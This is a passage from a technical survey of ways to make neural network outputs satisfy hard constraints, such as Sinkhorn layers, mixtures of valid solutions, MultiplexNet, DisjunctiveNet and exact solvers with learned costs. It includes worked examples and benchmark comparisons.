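The main obstacle is the size of the circuit. A 12×12 Warcraft grid has about 10⁴³ possible outputs, of which about 10¹⁰ are valid paths. Listing them one by one is impractical, so the method depends on a compiler that finds structure the paths share. In the worst case, the circuit grows exponentially with treewidth, a measure of how tightly the clauses are connected. Even with a good compiler, computing the likelihood took 14 seconds per batch on Warcraft.

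A much simpler layer is enough for simple rules. For "every cat is an animal" and "every dog is an animal", a layer can replace the probability of "animal" with the largest of the three probabilities. Applying the same threshold to every class then gives consistent labels. But a more expressive layer can still be more accurate. Ahmed and colleagues compared their semantic probabilistic layer with HMCNN, an earlier layer limited to simpler rules, on 12 classification tasks with class hierarchies. Both always satisfied the hierarchy, but the semantic probabilistic layer had a significantly higher exact-match rate on 11 tasks, such as 58.7% against 48.2% on images of microalgae.

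### Sinkhorn and top-k layers

For a single all-different group, a Sinkhorn layer turns a table of positive numbers into a soft permutation. It alternately divides each row and each column by its sum until all the sums are close to one. Suppose two cells can each hold 1 or 2:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Divide each value by its total | (0.529, 0.333) | (0.471, 0.667) |
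| Divide each cell by its total | (0.614, 0.386) | (0.414, 0.586) |
| Limit | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |

At the start, both cells favour 1. In the limit, they favour different values, and every step along the way has a gradient.

The output is still soft. A Sinkhorn layer guarantees a count penalty close to zero, but the uniform table also has one. Lowering the temperature makes the output more definite. In the example, dividing the scores (the logs of the starting numbers) by a temperature of 0.25 changes the limit from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.84 and 0.16, and dividing them by 0.1 gives 0.98 and 0.02. A matching algorithm then has to pick the permutation.

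A soft top-k layer does the same for the rule that exactly k switches are on. Before applying the sigmoid, it subtracts from every score the one number that makes the probabilities sum to k. For the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 with k = 2, that number is 0.5, and the probabilities are 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. Sinkhorn normalisation gives the same result if the table has one row per switch and two columns, "on" with total k and "off" with total n − k. CardNN, the network for choosing a fixed number of items, uses this Sinkhorn version. If all four scores are equal, the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which doesn't favour any pair.

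Overlapping groups are harder. A layer could enforce the totals of every row, column and block of a Sudoku, but in Gunther and Moon's experiment, rounding tables with correct totals rarely solved the hardest puzzles.

### Writing the output as a mixture of valid solutions

An undecided output such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) can also be an average of definite choices. Karalias, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints*, compute such an average and train on the valid solutions in it. For exactly k switches, each step does the following:

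1. Select the k largest entries, breaking ties by position.
2. Give this selection the largest weight that leaves a valid remainder. The weight is the smaller of two numbers: the smallest selected entry, and 1 minus the largest entry not selected.
3. Subtract the weighted selection, rescale the remainder so that it sums to k again, and repeat.

With k = 2 and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the first selection is (1, 1, 0, 0), and its weight is min(0.5, 1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Subtracting half of it leaves (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which rescales to (0, 0, 1, 1). This is already a valid solution, so the procedure ends with

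(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = ½ (1, 1, 0, 0) + ½ (0, 0, 1, 1).

A draw from this mixture always turns on exactly two switches, whereas drawing each switch independently may not. Similarly, the uniform Sudoku row is an equal mixture of the rows 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 1, 3 4 1 2 and 4 1 2 3.

The training loss is the average task cost over the mixture. For (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1), the procedure gives a weight of 0.6 to switches 1 and 2, 0.3 to switches 1 and 3, and 0.1 to switches 3 and 4. If these pairs cost 7, 5 and 9, the loss is 4.2 + 1.5 + 0.9 = 6.6. Moving 0.01 from the second switch to the third shifts that much weight from the first pair to the second, and the loss falls to 6.58. The loss therefore provides a gradient without a penalty term. After training, the program returns the cheapest solution in the mixture, which costs 5 here and can't cost more than the average.

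The entries must lie between 0 and 1 and sum to k before the procedure starts. Karalias and colleagues subtract the mean of the network's outputs, scale the differences and add k/n to each. For k = 1, this turns (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) into (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0).

The method extends to any constraint for which a program can quickly find the valid solution with the highest total score. For permutations this is a matching problem, and for spanning trees (sets of edges that connect a graph without loops) a greedy algorithm finds the solution. For independent sets, in which no two nodes are neighbours, the problem is NP-hard, so Karalias and colleagues use a looser description of the constraint. The problem is also NP-hard for Sudokus of arbitrary size, because a program that could find the highest-scoring valid grid could also determine whether a partly filled grid has a solution.

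### The Frank–Wolfe version

*Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank–Wolfe* (Rafiey, Xu and Karalias, 2026) lets the network output any list of numbers, even one that doesn't sum to k, and then builds a mixture of valid solutions close to that target. For the target (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and k = 2, the procedure starts at (1, 1, 0, 0), the highest-scoring valid solution if ties go to the first entries. The target minus this solution is (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the valid solution that scores highest on that difference is (0, 0, 1, 1). The point closest to the target on the line between the two solutions is halfway, so one update gives the same mixture as before.

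The mixture generally only approximates the target, and the guaranteed bound on the squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The approximation can affect the quality of the solutions but not their validity. Rafiey and colleagues also add the distance between the network's output and the mixture to the loss. This reintroduces a weight to tune, but the solutions are valid whatever its value.

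Each step needs only one search for a highest-scoring solution, and only this search changes from one constraint to another. On problems of choosing k sets, skipping the conversion to a sum of k made the method faster without reducing quality. But for permutations, Rafiey and colleagues kept a Sinkhorn layer before the procedure because the network did worse without it on problems unlike those in training.

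The steps still have to run one after another. *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles* (Soleymani, Karalias and colleagues, 2026) has the network produce many lists of scores at once and finds a valid solution for each in parallel. During training, a small optimisation problem assigns weights to these solutions. After training, the program returns the best solution.

### Decomposition against penalties and greedy rounding

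Rafiey and colleagues compared several methods on maximum coverage. Every method chooses exactly k sets, so the comparison measures how much those sets cover. None of the networks was optimised further on the test problems.

| | 500 random sets, k = 50 | 1,000 random sets, k = 100 | Railway, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 44,598 | 88,685 | 7,630 |
| Expected-distance penalty, greedy rounding | 44,209 | 88,473 | 7,595 |
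| Frank–Wolfe | 42,172 | 83,559 | 7,393 |
| Decomposition from 2025 | 41,248 | 81,357 | 7,412 |
| Random search, four minutes | 36,787 | 70,527 | 7,367 |
| CardNN | 33,056 | 65,793 | 7,193 |

Bu and colleagues' penalty method covered more than Frank–Wolfe in five of the six settings tested, including the three above. Frank–Wolfe was faster in all six, but the ordinary greedy algorithm covered more and took less time than either.

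This is weak evidence for penalties, though, because the results may come mostly from the rounding. Karalias and colleagues report that the same greedy rounding performs as well, and sometimes better, when it starts from random noise or all zeros instead of the network's output. They therefore count this rounding as a method without learning.

Guaranteed validity also doesn't make a solution good. In the quadratic assignment problem, each facility must get its own location, and the cost depends on the flows and distances between facilities. The Frank–Wolfe version's average cost was 26.4% above the reference, and it took 1.56 seconds. Soleymani and colleagues matched that cost in 0.036 seconds, although on different hardware. A classical heuristic came within 0.04% of the reference in one second. For 500 cities, the Frank–Wolfe tours were 7.3% longer than the shortest, or 6.9% longer with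 an additional learned step. A heuristic produced tours only 0.93% longer than the shortest and was also faster.

The learned methods are more useful where standard heuristics fail or take too long. On coverage problems designed to make the greedy algorithm choose poorly, the parallel method covered 21 to 30% more. On very large random problems, it reached about 95 to 97% of the greedy algorithm's coverage in less than 1% of the time.

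### Either-or rules on numbers

Some rules allow several separate ranges, such as "x is at least 2 or at most −2". In *MultiplexNet* (2022), Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues give each alternative its own branch, which transforms the network's raw output z so that it always satisfies that alternative. With g(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, the two branches are

x = 2 + g(z) and x = −2 − g(−z).

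For z = 0.5, the two branches return 2.97 and −2.47. A categorical output selects the branch, and the training loss averages over both, weighted by that output's probabilities. Both branches satisfy the rule, so selecting the wrong one makes the result less accurate but can't violate it.

Hoernle and colleagues compared this with a DL2 penalty on CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups, such as trees. The rule requires every class in one group to be much more probable than all the classes outside that group combined. The results are in percent.

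| | Class correct | Group correct | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 75.0 | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| DL2 penalty | 75.3 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
| Network that predicts the group first | 71.2 | 84.7 | 100 |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4 | 85.4 | 100 |

The penalty raised satisfaction of the rule by only two percentage points. MultiplexNet reached 100%, but its class accuracy was slightly lower than that of the network without the rule. It still put 14.6% of the images in the wrong group, because the rule requires a confident choice of group but doesn't require that choice to be correct.

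MultiplexNet requires the whole constraint to be written as a list of alternatives. Twenty independent rules with two options each produce about a million alternatives, and the Warcraft paths would require billions.

*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) handles rules that depend on the input, such as "if it is hot, run the chiller at 45% or more, or the fan at 75% or more". Its layer moves an invalid output to the nearest valid one using linear programming, which optimises a linear function over a convex region. But separate ranges don't form a convex region. If an output y between 0 and 10 must be at most 3 or at least 7, the smallest convex region containing both ranges is the whole interval from 0 to 10, so a naive version of the layer would accept a prediction of 4.5.

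Pal and Li avoid this by adding the distance from the prediction as a second coordinate before they fill in the region. The nearest valid points are then (3, 1.5) and (7, 2.5). A mixture with weight λ on the first point has a second coordinate of 1.5λ + 2.5(1 − λ), which is smallest at λ = 1, so the layer returns 3.

The guarantee requires a solver that returns a corner of the region. If the prediction is 5, the valid values 3 and 7 tie at distance 2, and a solver that doesn't always return a corner could return their average, 5, which is invalid. The simplex algorithm always returns a corner, but some other solvers don't. Training also needs an approximation. In the example, the answer stays at 3 when the prediction changes slightly, so the gradient is zero, and Pal and Li instead compute the gradient from a smoothed version of the problem.

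With several rules, the exact version must consider every combination of alternatives. A faster version treats each rule separately but loses the guarantee. The exact version took 0.013 seconds per input with five active rules and 0.92 seconds with ten, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for the faster version. A network trained with a penalty takes less than a millionth of a second on Pal and Li's small cooling-control task.

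They also tested the layer on identifying blood cell types from gene activity, where known marker genes suggest which types are likely. The table gives rule satisfaction and the F1 score, both in percent, for the smallest and largest training sets.

| | Rules, 12 cells | F1, 12 cells | Rules, 469 cells | F1, 469 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 10.5 | 23.2 | 74.2 | 70.9 |
| Penalty | 4.6 | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.5 |
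| Penalty after ordinary training | 18.0 | 22.4 | 77.8 | 64.8 |
| Separate rules | 70.9 | 32.4 | 85.6 | 64.3 |
| All combinations | 90.8 | 32.6 | 88.2 | 66.6 |

Pal and Li write that the exact version satisfies the rules in 100% of samples whose rules don't contradict each other, but their detailed results range from 88% to 95%. Contradictory rules probably don't explain the whole gap, since a baseline that only follows the rules reached 98%. The results may also understate how well the penalty can work, because they didn't tune any of the methods individually. Training with the penalty satisfied the rules less often than ordinary training did, which suggests that the penalty was poorly set up.

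### Passing learned scores to an exact solver

For interlocking rules such as Sudoku's, a solver can compute the final answer from the network's output. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict, for each pair of cells, a table of costs for the digits they could hold. If two cells must differ, the nine entries in which they hold the same digit should have a high cost. An exact solver then finds the grid with the lowest total cost.

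Defresne and colleagues' network learns these costs from solved Sudoku puzzles without calling the solver. A standard approach is to predict each cell from all the others. But once the network has learned the row rule, the other eight digits in a row are enough to determine the missing one, so the column and block rules no longer receive a gradient. To make the network learn those rules too, they ignore ten randomly chosen cells at each prediction.

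The method failed on the test puzzles without this change, but with it all ten training runs solved all 1,000 puzzles with 17 clues, after about four minutes of training on 100 grids. A recurrent relational network trained on 180,000 grids solved 96.6%. SATNet, which replaces the exact solver with a smooth relaxation, solved 86%, but it did far worse on Xu and colleagues' harder set.

The solver guarantees only the rules it is given. If the network fails to learn a column rule, the solver can return a grid with duplicates in that column. On Futoshiki, a puzzle that also has "greater than" signs between cells, one of the ten runs failed to solve every test grid. When the rules are known, giving them to the solver directly is safer, with the network used only for what is uncertain, such as reading handwritten clues. The visual Sudoku system that combines a calibrated digit classifier with a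 constraint solver works this way.

Exact solving can take exponential time. The method of Defresne and colleagues trains without the solver when the solutions are complete, but if the clues appear only as unlabelled images, it has to call the solver during training to fill in the missing digits.

### When a penalty with a check is enough

For a single all-different group or a single count, decoding can guarantee that the output satisfies the constraint without a special layer. A penalty then only has to help the network produce better scores.

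When a rule takes little compute to check, a program can accept the valid outputs and send only the invalid ones to a solver. On the grid paths, a network trained with semantic loss and the entropy of valid outputs would send 8.4% of the inputs to the solver. Every returned path would be valid, as with the semantic probabilistic layer. This works only if the solver finishes in time or the system can decline to answer. It also doesn't correct paths that are valid but wrong.

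Penalties also suit rules that may be wrong. If two marker genes point to different cell types, no output can satisfy both rules, and Pal and Li's layer returns the network's prediction unchanged. Training with a penalty can instead produce a compromise between the rules. Even a correct rule can cause harm in situations its designers did not foresee. Hoernle and colleagues give the example of an autonomous system that may have to do something undesirable to avoid a worse outcome.

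The following table matches common constraints to methods.

| Constraint | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All different in one group | Sinkhorn layer or penalty, then matching | Doesn't extend to overlapping groups |
| Exactly k switches on | Top-k selection or a mixture of valid solutions | Valid choices can still be poor |
| Spanning trees | Mixture of valid solutions | Repeated searches during training |
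| Logical formula with a small circuit | Semantic probabilistic layer | The circuit can grow exponentially |
| A few either-or rules on numbers | MultiplexNet, or DisjunctiveNet if they depend on the input | Combinations multiply with each rule |
| Overlapping groups, as in Sudoku | Exact solver with learned scores | No useful limit on the worst-case run time |
| Rules that are easy to check and rarely broken | Penalty, checker and repair | Repair can fail or take too long |
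| Uncertain or contradictory rules | Penalty | No guarantee |
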